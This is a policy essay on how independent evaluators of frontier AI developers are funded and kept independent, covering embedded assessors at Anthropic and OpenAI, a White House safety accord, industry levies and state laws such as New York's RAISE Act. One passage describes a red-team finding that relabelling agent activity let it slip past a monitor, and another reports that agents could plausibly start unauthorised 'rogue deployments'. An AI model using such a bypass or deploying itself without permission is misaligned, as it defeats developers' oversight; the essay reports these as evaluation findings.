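Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outsiders usually come to evaluate a frontier developer because the developer either agrees to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one. They argue that the developer controls the terms in both cases, including what the evaluators test and what they can release. Most of the paper's authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in better terms for evaluators but also have experience of the problem.

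Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, has been cited as an example of a developer paying for its own evaluation. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it could lose the contract without much trouble, whereas a small evaluator with two or three clients could not.

However, Accenture and Anthropic also announced a partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its employees to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and help clients adopt it. A harsh evaluation could put that larger relationship at risk. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and then overlooked signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Accenture has done anything similar, but the example shows why an evaluator's other business with a company matters as well as what it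 earns from the evaluation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the company's own standard that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would probably pass a test based on its total revenue, but it is harder to judge whether it would pass one based on the value of its whole relationship with Anthropic.

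An AI company's rival can also own part of its assessor. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. It is now one of the assessors of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Anthropic's share was reportedly small and probably gives it little influence over Goodfire's findings, but OpenAI could cite the investment to dispute findings it disliked.

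Some assessors also offer software. Apollo Research has a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a tool called Docent for analysing how AI agents behave. If an AI company became a large customer for such a tool, the assessor would have a reason to keep that company happy even if the assessment itself were free.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has proposed minimum conditions for embedded work, which Charnock and colleagues endorse. Evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report. How much business counts as significant is open to argument.

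### What embedded assessors can see and publish

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. For example, the monitor checked only activity labelled as coming from a particular program, so changing the label with a single setting let an agent's activity bypass it. METR reported that some weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

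In July and August, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI initially planned for two days but agreed to extra visits, which brought the total to six. The investigators still couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

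In September the heads of both companies promised employee-like access to outside evaluators. Three of the arrangements that followed are quite different in length and scope:

| Assessor | Company | Team | Length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Ongoing | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people | Four months | Whether models try to subvert human control |
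| Transluce | OpenAI | An onsite team | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

At Anthropic, the METR team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment staff. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can then say publicly whether it considers the removals justified, but not what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, who include Accenture and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, have less access and more limited publishing rights.

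The right to comment on removals is a useful protection. Suppose METR finds that a monitor misses a third of the dangerous actions in a test, and Anthropic removes the figure because it would help attackers. METR could still warn readers that the removal made the report look too reassuring. A developer that abused the rule would therefore risk embarrassment.

METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce work as embedded assessors at OpenAI within an agreed scope. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The document also includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

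Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's additional right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo will look at whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about doing so. If OpenAI denied it access to an important part of the training process, Apollo could at least tell readers that its conclusions didn't cover that part.

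The agreement with Transluce is narrower. Transluce's team will review the tests OpenAI already uses to detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The review could reveal that a reassuring result came from a weak test, but the six-week pilot is too short to follow a model through later changes.

Critics quickly compared these terms with the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot didn't meet Altman's commitment.

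OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access later. Starting small also lets both sides learn how to protect secrets before the assessors see more of them. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers change their internal models and safeguards so often that a four-month study may be out of date by the time people read it.

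### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a voluntary safety accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The signatories agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

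The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. They are also supposed to set up internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by then. They should have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027, and they will aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance.

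An external auditor can get most of its income from the company that hires it, and few people would call such an auditor independent. The change from "independent" to "external" may just be loose drafting, though.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The dated commitments don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how much access the auditor gets or whether the results will be public. "Hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors were reporting false pollution readings. The companies also had only four weeks to find an auditor, which favours firms they already know.

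A company might instead try to meet the pledge with an assessor it doesn't pay. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessors as part of honoring the accord, and one of them, METR, takes no money from AI companies. On 1 January, one signatory could have several research groups working in its offices while another has a consulting firm that reads its policies and sends a private report, and both could say they had kept the pledge.

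### Dependence without payment

If a charity employed Anna, the fairground inspector, she wouldn't lose any income by failing a ride owner's wheel. But if the law didn't require an inspection, the owner could decide whether to let her in. The charity's donors support it because it inspects the biggest wheels in the country. If the owner never invited Anna back after a blunt report, the charity could lose donations worth more than an inspection fee.

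With enough donations, METR, an AI evaluator, could pay for the tokens it now gets free to test models already on sale. But no evaluator can test an unreleased model if the developer refuses access, however much money it raises.

Researchers who test models without an invitation have even less protection. They risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to punish or sue people who test its models in good faith. Charnock and colleagues recommend adding this promise to embedded assessors' contracts too, because fear of a lawsuit can lead an evaluator to test less or soften a conclusion.

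They also warn that developers may be more willing to invite evaluators when they expect good results. If a company lets outsiders examine five well-designed systems but not a sixth that worries its own engineers, all five reports can be accurate and still give the public a false impression. Agreeing in advance on regular assessments, or on events that trigger one, would make this kind of selection harder.

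Personal relationships create another kind of dependence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to decline the job under the rules for accountants. An accountant who had dated or lived with someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest.

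SE Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders, so a team of six is a big commitment for METR, but it's small compared with a company that trains and uses models year-round.

The lack of authority seems to be the more serious weakness. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. These examiners and inspectors have a legal right to be there, so a bank or plant can't remove them if it dislikes a report, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

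METR replies that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Readers can use these disclosures to discount a favourable finding, but can't work out from them how much to discount it. Charnock and colleagues accept that close relationships could lead evaluators to soften their findings, but oppose excluding everyone with past connections to an AI developer because so few people have the necessary skills.

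One suggestion is to rotate evaluators between assessments, since people who return to the same company may become too comfortable with it. Inspectors of clothing and toy factories found slightly fewer violations when a team member had visited the factory before. But a new evaluator has to spend weeks learning how a developer's systems fit together, and a small organisation may have nobody else to send. Instead of rotating evaluators, it could have colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings.

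Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they assess. Barnes wrote that the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. Charnock and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Wanting jobs at banks didn't seem to make US state bank examiners more lenient, but the pay gap in AI may be much larger. A long cooling-off period could discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

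METR's record provides some evidence that an evaluator can depend on developers for access and still criticise them. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developers' permission. A METR study published in October found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave METR further access after it criticised their safeguards.

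Those reports also helped the companies, which could fix the weaknesses before an attacker or an AI agent exploited them. A report that gave a developer good reason to postpone a profitable model would be a harder test of the relationship, especially if a competitor was about to release its own.

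## Why should AI developers pay, and what are the objections?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to pay for outside testing, but some of their leaders now think the whole industry should contribute. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a body, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most capable models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also suggests an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight.

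Campaigners for stricter rules often support charging developers. ControlAI, a campaign group, suggests charging the companies that an AI regulator oversees, as the FDA does. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group ARI, proposes starting with government examiners. If private examiners joined later, developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator runs. Anthropic (2026) would accept either government money or a common industry fund. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress fund the government's testers and that each large developer hire its own auditor for yearly audits.

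The companies' support is weak evidence that industry funding is a good idea, because they may expect an industry-funded body to be more lenient than a federal agency.

### Charging those who create the risk

The moral argument is that developers create the risk and profit from the product, so they should pay to have it checked. Kalkar and colleagues make this argument and also cite the economist Steven Shavell, who wrote in the early 1980s about how to make companies careful.

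Shavell compared letting victims sue after an accident with regulating companies beforehand. Lawsuits work well when a company understands its risks better than the government does, because the company can choose the cheapest precaution. They also save money, since courts act only when something goes wrong. But they work badly if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or if victims are unlikely to win in court.

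Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so it would be worth spending $1 billion to remove the risk. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would save money by skipping the precaution, which is why a regulator has to require it.

Researchers disagree about whether AI companies spend too little on safety because they couldn't pay for a catastrophe. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this a major reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence of this problem among the major developers and puts more weight on competition, which rewards quick releases. The answer probably depends on the disaster, since a large developer could pay for a $5 billion cyberattack but none could pay for a severe pandemic.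 Victims might also struggle to prove which company was responsible if several AI systems interacted to cause the harm.

Shavell's reasoning is a good argument for compulsory safety checks, but it doesn't show who should pay for them, because a regulator could order the precaution in the example even if taxpayers paid its staff. Kalkar and colleagues think making companies fund verification would address both the companies' information advantage and their tendency to underspend on safety. However, a company can pay a levy without revealing anything about its models, so testers would still need a right of access. A fixed levy also gives a developer no reason to be more careful, because the developer owes the same amount however careful it is.

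A better economic reason for charging developers is that testing is part of the cost of making a model. If a model would earn its developer $8 million but needs $10 million of testing, it probably isn't worth releasing. But the developer would still release it if taxpayers paid for the tests. This argument favours a fee that depends on how much testing each model needs.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that one serious accident could damage the whole AI industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. Every developer therefore benefits when its rivals are tested, but each would prefer the others to pay, which is a reason to make payment compulsory. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats this kind of collective action problem as central to AI regulation.

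### Salaries and growing workloads

AI companies pay high salaries for the skills that testers need. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. At that price, the $10 million that Congress set aside in 2024 for the government's AI testers would pay for about ten engineers and leave nothing for computing. Thomas and Hassabis both conclude that industry should provide most of the money.

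This is a strong argument for a bigger budget, but the money could come from taxpayers instead. When the FDA sped up its drug reviews, the amount it could spend on staff seemed to matter much more than where the money came from. Pay rules can also limit hiring more than the budget does. Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million, so he wants a private body to do the testing. OpenAI and ARI would instead give government testers special hiring rules, which Congress could create with or without a fee on developers.

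Supporters also expect industry funding to grow with the technology. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. If a company doubled that spending, its contribution would double without a new vote in Congress.

Capital spending is only a rough guide to the amount of testing needed. One enormous model may need a single round of tests, while ten cheap variants of an older model may need ten. A fee for each model would match the amount of testing more closely, but it would give developers a reason to describe a new model as a small update. Fees can also fall behind costs, as several British fees have.

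### What $100 million would mean

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. If OpenAI alone paid for a $100 million annual testing budget for the whole industry, it would spend 0.2% of that revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. If it passed the full cost on to customers evenly, a $20 subscription would go up by 4 cents.

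A larger testing programme would be a more significant expense for AI developers. FINRA has a budget of $1.7 billion and 4,200 employees, according to the Washington Examiner's *The fifth branch of government needs to go*. Matching that budget would take 3.4% of OpenAI's revenue, although FINRA oversees far more companies than an AI tester would.

Delay could cost a developer more than the fee. Hassabis wants companies to submit their models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI earns about $4.1 billion in 30 days, so if a new model would raise its revenue by 10%, waiting a month would cost it about $410 million, four times the testing budget. A developer might be willing to pay more for a faster review, as drug companies were in 1992.

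The fact that leading developers can clearly afford $100 million doesn't mean they should pay it. Taxpayers can afford AI testing too, at about 30 cents a year for each American. Saving them so little wouldn't justify accepting a less independent tester.

The saving to taxpayers may matter more politically. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, expects the White House to like the idea that AI companies, rather than taxpayers, would pay. Taxpayers might still bear part of the cost. If the fee were deductible as an ordinary business expense, a profitable company paying the 21% federal corporate tax rate would save $21 million in tax for every $100 million it contributed.

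### Should the public pay for its own protection?

A test that stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon protects everyone, including people who never use AI. Governments normally pay for national security out of taxes, so perhaps they should pay for these tests too. American meat packers made a similar argument in 1906 and succeeded in having the government pay for meat inspection.

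In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want only non-industry money to fund defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies would pay for shared testing tools. They also doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an American body as a judge of international standards if American companies funded it.

The best reply is that the public doesn't always have a duty to pay for what benefits it. Everyone near a factory benefits when it filters its smoke, but the factory normally buys the filter because it makes the smoke. Similarly, it is reasonable for a developer to pay to find out whether its own model is dangerous.

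This reply works less well for research the government would need anyway, such as tracking what foreign models can do or studying how terrorists might make a weapon. One sensible division would be to charge developers for tests of their own models and fund general research from taxes. Some cases would still be awkward, such as when a tester invents a way to detect deception in one company's model and then uses it on every other model for years.

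### Would testers go easy on the companies that pay?

Kahn describes several complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of putting the brokerage firms that fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it may be inclined to look for misconduct by brokers.

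These complaints don't show that industry funding is the cause. Brokers help govern FINRA as well as fund it, with 10 industry members and 12 public members on its board. A body could charge AI developers without giving them board seats. Evidence from other regulators is mixed. Studies of drug approvals found little sign that industry fees alone made the FDA lenient, but one study of American banks found that higher fees led to softer supervision.

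A publicly funded testing body depends on politicians. Thomas argues that the president can now dismiss the leaders of supposedly independent agencies at will, so a private body with its own income may be better protected. The director of the government's main AI testing centre resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn.

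Capture is a bigger concern in AI than in most industries because very few companies build the most capable models. No single company can threaten the budget of an audit regulator funded by thousands of listed companies, but if only five developers fund an AI tester, any one of them might be able to threaten its budget. Thomas proposes charging the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would weaken each developer's influence, though some of the largest computing providers, such as Google, also build leading models.

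### Smaller companies, universities and free models

Suppose five developers have to raise $100 million between them. The table compares dividing it equally with charging each company 0.1% of its revenue.

| Developer | Revenue | Equal share | Equal share as % of revenue | Charge at 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $20 million | 0.04% | $50 million |
| B | $30 billion | $20 million | 0.07% | $30 million |
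| C | $15 billion | $20 million | 0.13% | $15 million |
| D | $4.5 billion | $20 million | 0.44% | $4.5 million |
| E | $500 million | $20 million | 4% | $500,000 |

An equal fee takes a hundred times as large a share of E's revenue as of A's, and A might even support it to keep E out of the market. Charging by revenue is easier on E, but it makes the tester more dependent on A, which then supplies half of the tester's income. That is a far larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to the bank regulator that failed to control it.

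Thomas replies that any cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of the computing power needed to build a leading model. That is true for a company that spends $1 billion on training, since $20 million would add only 2%, but less true for a company that improves an existing model cheaply.

Most proposals would therefore leave smaller developers out. ARI's would cover only companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's sets a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but also requires more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Very few universities would come close to meeting either set of criteria. Thomas wants a government agency to set the thresholds because large companies have an interest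 in where they are set.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. A developer may earn nothing from a model it gives away, and can't stop others from removing its safeguards. Hassabis would still test such a model if it was capable enough, because its danger doesn't depend on its price. Thomas would have the government test open-weight models at public expense and keep a list of those American companies may offer.

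His charge on computing power would also make people who run open-weight models on American computers contribute. But university scientists who rent the same computers to study galaxies would have to pay it too. If providers had to raise $100 million from $500 billion of computing sales, the rate would be 0.02%, and a laboratory that spent $1 million would pay $200. Few laboratories would notice, but charging them doesn't fit the argument that those who create the risk should pay.

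### Could companies simply leave?

If one country charges developers and others don't, companies could move their researchers abroad or stop offering their best models to that country's citizens.

A company couldn't avoid the charge by moving abroad if the charge depended on where it sells. Hassabis says his framework could cover leading models from any country. Thomas would stop American cloud companies from offering a foreign model that hadn't passed the same tests, though he accepts that determined individuals would still get around the ban. Giving up American customers would cost a large developer far more than 0.2% of revenue. Big online platforms have taken the European Commission to court over its supervisory fee, but they all paid it in 2025.

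The threat is more serious for a small country. If it charges each developer $20 million, a company that expects to make $15 million there will leave. It could charge 0.2% of local sales instead, but $200 million of sales would bring in only $400,000, less than half the cost of one of Thomas's engineers. Small countries would probably do better to share the work. Google has suggested that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' test results, and Thomas thinks this is the best long-term solution.

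If a developer withdraws a model from a country, someone abroad could still use it to attack the country's hospitals, and the country's own testers might lose their chance to examine it.

### When a fee becomes a licence

Free-market critics worry about the power that may come with the fees. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that requiring developers to get a certificate before releasing a model could let a private body decide which companies were allowed to compete. It notes that a federal appeals court thought FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The *Washington Examiner* article on the "fifth branch" objects that Congress has given such bodies the power to tax and regulate without the usual protections.

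Voluntary testing can raise the same concern. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) argues that a government testing scheme with secret criteria could become as restrictive as licensing. People might also suspect that a company passed because of its political connections.

A year later, a more favourable Washington Examiner article, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), replies that AI develops too quickly for ordinary federal rulemaking. But the best reply is that a government can collect a levy without making permission depend on payment. If a developer doesn't pay, the government can sue for the debt while the developer continues to sell its models.

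OpenAI's proposal would also require the most capable models to go through a government evaluation before release, but the agency could only recommend changes, not block the release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. With Congress funding the agency, developers would have a reason to lobby for a small budget, because an understaffed agency would be more likely to miss deadlines. A compulsory levy would make that harder, provided the companies didn't control the amount.

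Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours a federal agency with the power to block AI releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). ControlAI wants developers to need a licence. An agency could have these powers even if taxes paid for all its work, so opposing a licence isn't a reason to oppose a fee.

The Cato Institute proposes a network of competing private evaluators, each specialising in a risk such as cyberattacks, with federal agencies making any decision to block a model. It recognises that companies might look for the easiest evaluator, and suggests a minimum federal standard to prevent this. Such a standard may not be enough if developers can choose who applies it. In Chile, car-testing companies became more lenient when a competitor arrived, even though they all had to apply the same government rules.

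## What do AI laws and bills already make developers pay?

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge the largest AI developers for the cost of overseeing them. Illinois will require developers to have a yearly outside audit, which they will normally have to pay for. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would combine a small registration fee with audits by firms that the developers hire. The European Union charges big online platforms for their supervision but has no similar levy on companies that build general-purpose AI models.

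The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What a developer has to pay for | Who chooses the outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 | A share of the oversight office's costs | No outside check required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted, audits from 2028 | A yearly audit | The developer |
| California, SB 53 | Enacted | Nothing | No outside check required |
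| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Nothing, unless it wants an audit | The developer, from a state register |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Bill | A registration fee, a yearly audit and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | The developer |
| European Union, AI Act | Enacted | Certificates for some high-risk systems | The developer |

Measures in New York and Illinois and California's SB 53 all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI. They differ more in who pays for checking developers' reports.

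### New York's levy

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

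Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's Department of Financial Services must charge the developers it covers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, including "all direct and indirect costs". The levy therefore recovers the full cost, including rent and lawyers as well as the officials who read the companies' reports. The department already charges banks and insurers for its work, so it has experience dividing such costs among companies.

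The money will support DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new office in the department. DIGIT got its first full-time employee, a deputy director, in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It has since opened registration, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

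"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the law doesn't specify in proportion to what. DIGIT has the power to settle this by regulation, and its choice could matter a great deal to individual companies. Suppose it has to raise $6 million from three developers:

| | Conglomerate | AI company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, including affiliates | $400 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Frontier models used in New York | 3 | 6 | 3 |
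| **Equal shares** | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Shares by revenue** | $5.32 million | $665,000 | $13,000 |
| **Shares by number of models** | $1.5 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

The start-up would pay least if DIGIT split the cost in proportion to revenue, but the conglomerate would pay almost 90% of the bill, mainly because it sells a lot of phones and advertising. DIGIT could count only revenue from AI, which seems fairer, but it would then have to decide how much of a phone's price is for the AI inside it, much as Ofcom has to separate a discussion forum from file storage.

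DIGIT would be wise to publish whatever formula it chooses as a regulation before billing any developers. A court annulled the European Commission's fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal document. New York courts would apply different law, but a company facing a $5 million bill would also have reason to look for a procedural mistake.

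### What New York's levy will buy

The levy will mostly pay for handling documents. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and normally send DIGIT a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. DIGIT must review the incident reports and, from 2028, publish an annual report.

The law does not require DIGIT to test models or developers to hire outside testers. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

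DIGIT can adopt further rules on reporting and publication. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this broad power with California's SB 53, which gives the responsible state agency no equivalent. But New York's levy covers only the cost of administering the existing law, so the state would probably have to amend the law before charging developers for a testing laboratory.

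The law also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. This applies even to developers based in other states if New Yorkers can use the model. Free-market critics object to AI fees that work like a licence, and this requirement gives them some reason to worry, although DIGIT doesn't assess a model's safety before accepting payment.

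The penalties for not paying are fairly mild. After a hearing, DIGIT can collect an amount equal to the unpaid share. It can also fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement. A full year of these fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company the levy covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and up to $3 million for later ones, but the law doesn't list failure to pay the levy among the violations that carry these larger penalties.

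### Companies with no revenue

A company that earned less than $500 million last year owes New York nothing, even if it has spent billions of dollars on AI. In late October, state legislators Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright introduced a bill that would extend some of the law's requirements to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

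If the levy also applied to these companies, DIGIT's choice of formula would matter even more. If the cost were split in proportion to revenue, a company with no products would still pay nothing, just as the EU's profit-based cap can exempt a loss-making platform. Splitting it in proportion to spending on AI would make the company pay, and spending may also be a better guide to how powerful its unreleased models are.

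The bill would also require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies can't "run circles around them". People with that background are expensive, so if the state employed the examiners and paid them from the levy, the $6 million in the example might cover only a handful. If developers hired them instead, the state would save money, but each developer could look for the most lenient licensed examiner.

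### Audits in Illinois and verifiers elsewhere

Illinois requires more outside checking than New York. From 2028, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which advises legislators on AI bills. Because the developer has to arrange the audit, it will normally choose and pay the auditor.

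The auditor must be financially independent of the developer. This rule clearly applies to an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is harder to apply to an audit firm that owns no shares but gets 80% of its income from one developer. If Illinois counts such a firm as independent, the rule will not address the main problem with the auditee-pays model.

The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's. That collapse should deter other auditors, but Andersen faced the same risk and approved the accounts anyway. AI auditors may also have less to fear than accountants, since a false profit figure usually comes to light within a few years, while an unsafe model may never cause a visible accident.

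California has started by regulating AI auditors rather than developers. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers under a government licence or designation. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO. A pilot scheme in Connecticut also designates verifiers without requiring developers to use them.

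If verification is voluntary, a careful company might pay for a report to reassure business customers, but a company that expected a bad report could choose not to request one. A register can still be useful preparation, because a state that later makes audits compulsory will need enough qualified auditors.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state should license IVOs, and legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. By then they should be able to see how New York divides its first charge among developers, but no Illinois audit will have taken place.

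States often copy each other's AI laws. New York took its definitions of frontier developers from California, according to DWT. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One state's funding clause could spread in the same way, even if it is badly drafted.

### The FRONTIER Act's registration fee

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, has a registration section much like New York's. Large frontier developers would have to file almost the same disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and pay a fee. The bill counts a frontier developer as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A start-up with modest sales and a huge training budget would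 therefore have to pay, although one with no sales would not.

New York's levy covers the cost of administering the whole "article", which contains all the law's rules for frontier developers. The federal fee, by contrast, would have to be "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", which deals only with registration.

Suppose the federal office costs $50 million a year, including $500,000 to run the register, and ten developers share the bill equally. Each would pay $50,000 under the FRONTIER Act's wording and $5 million under New York's. Under the FRONTIER Act's wording, taxpayers would have to cover the other $49.5 million, including the cost of reading incident reports and licensing verifiers.

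Even the small fee could go unspent, like the Environmental Protection Agency's engine fees. The fee clause requires the department to "charge and collect" the money but doesn't itself allow the department to spend it. Congress would have to authorize the spending in another clause or in an appropriation.

A developer that didn't pay on time would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The yearly penalty is 73 times the fee in the example, so almost any developer would pay the fee.

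### Hiring an auditor under the FRONTIER Act

Every large developer would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

To keep the auditor independent, the bill bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It also bars the developer from tying any payment, or its size, to the audit's result.

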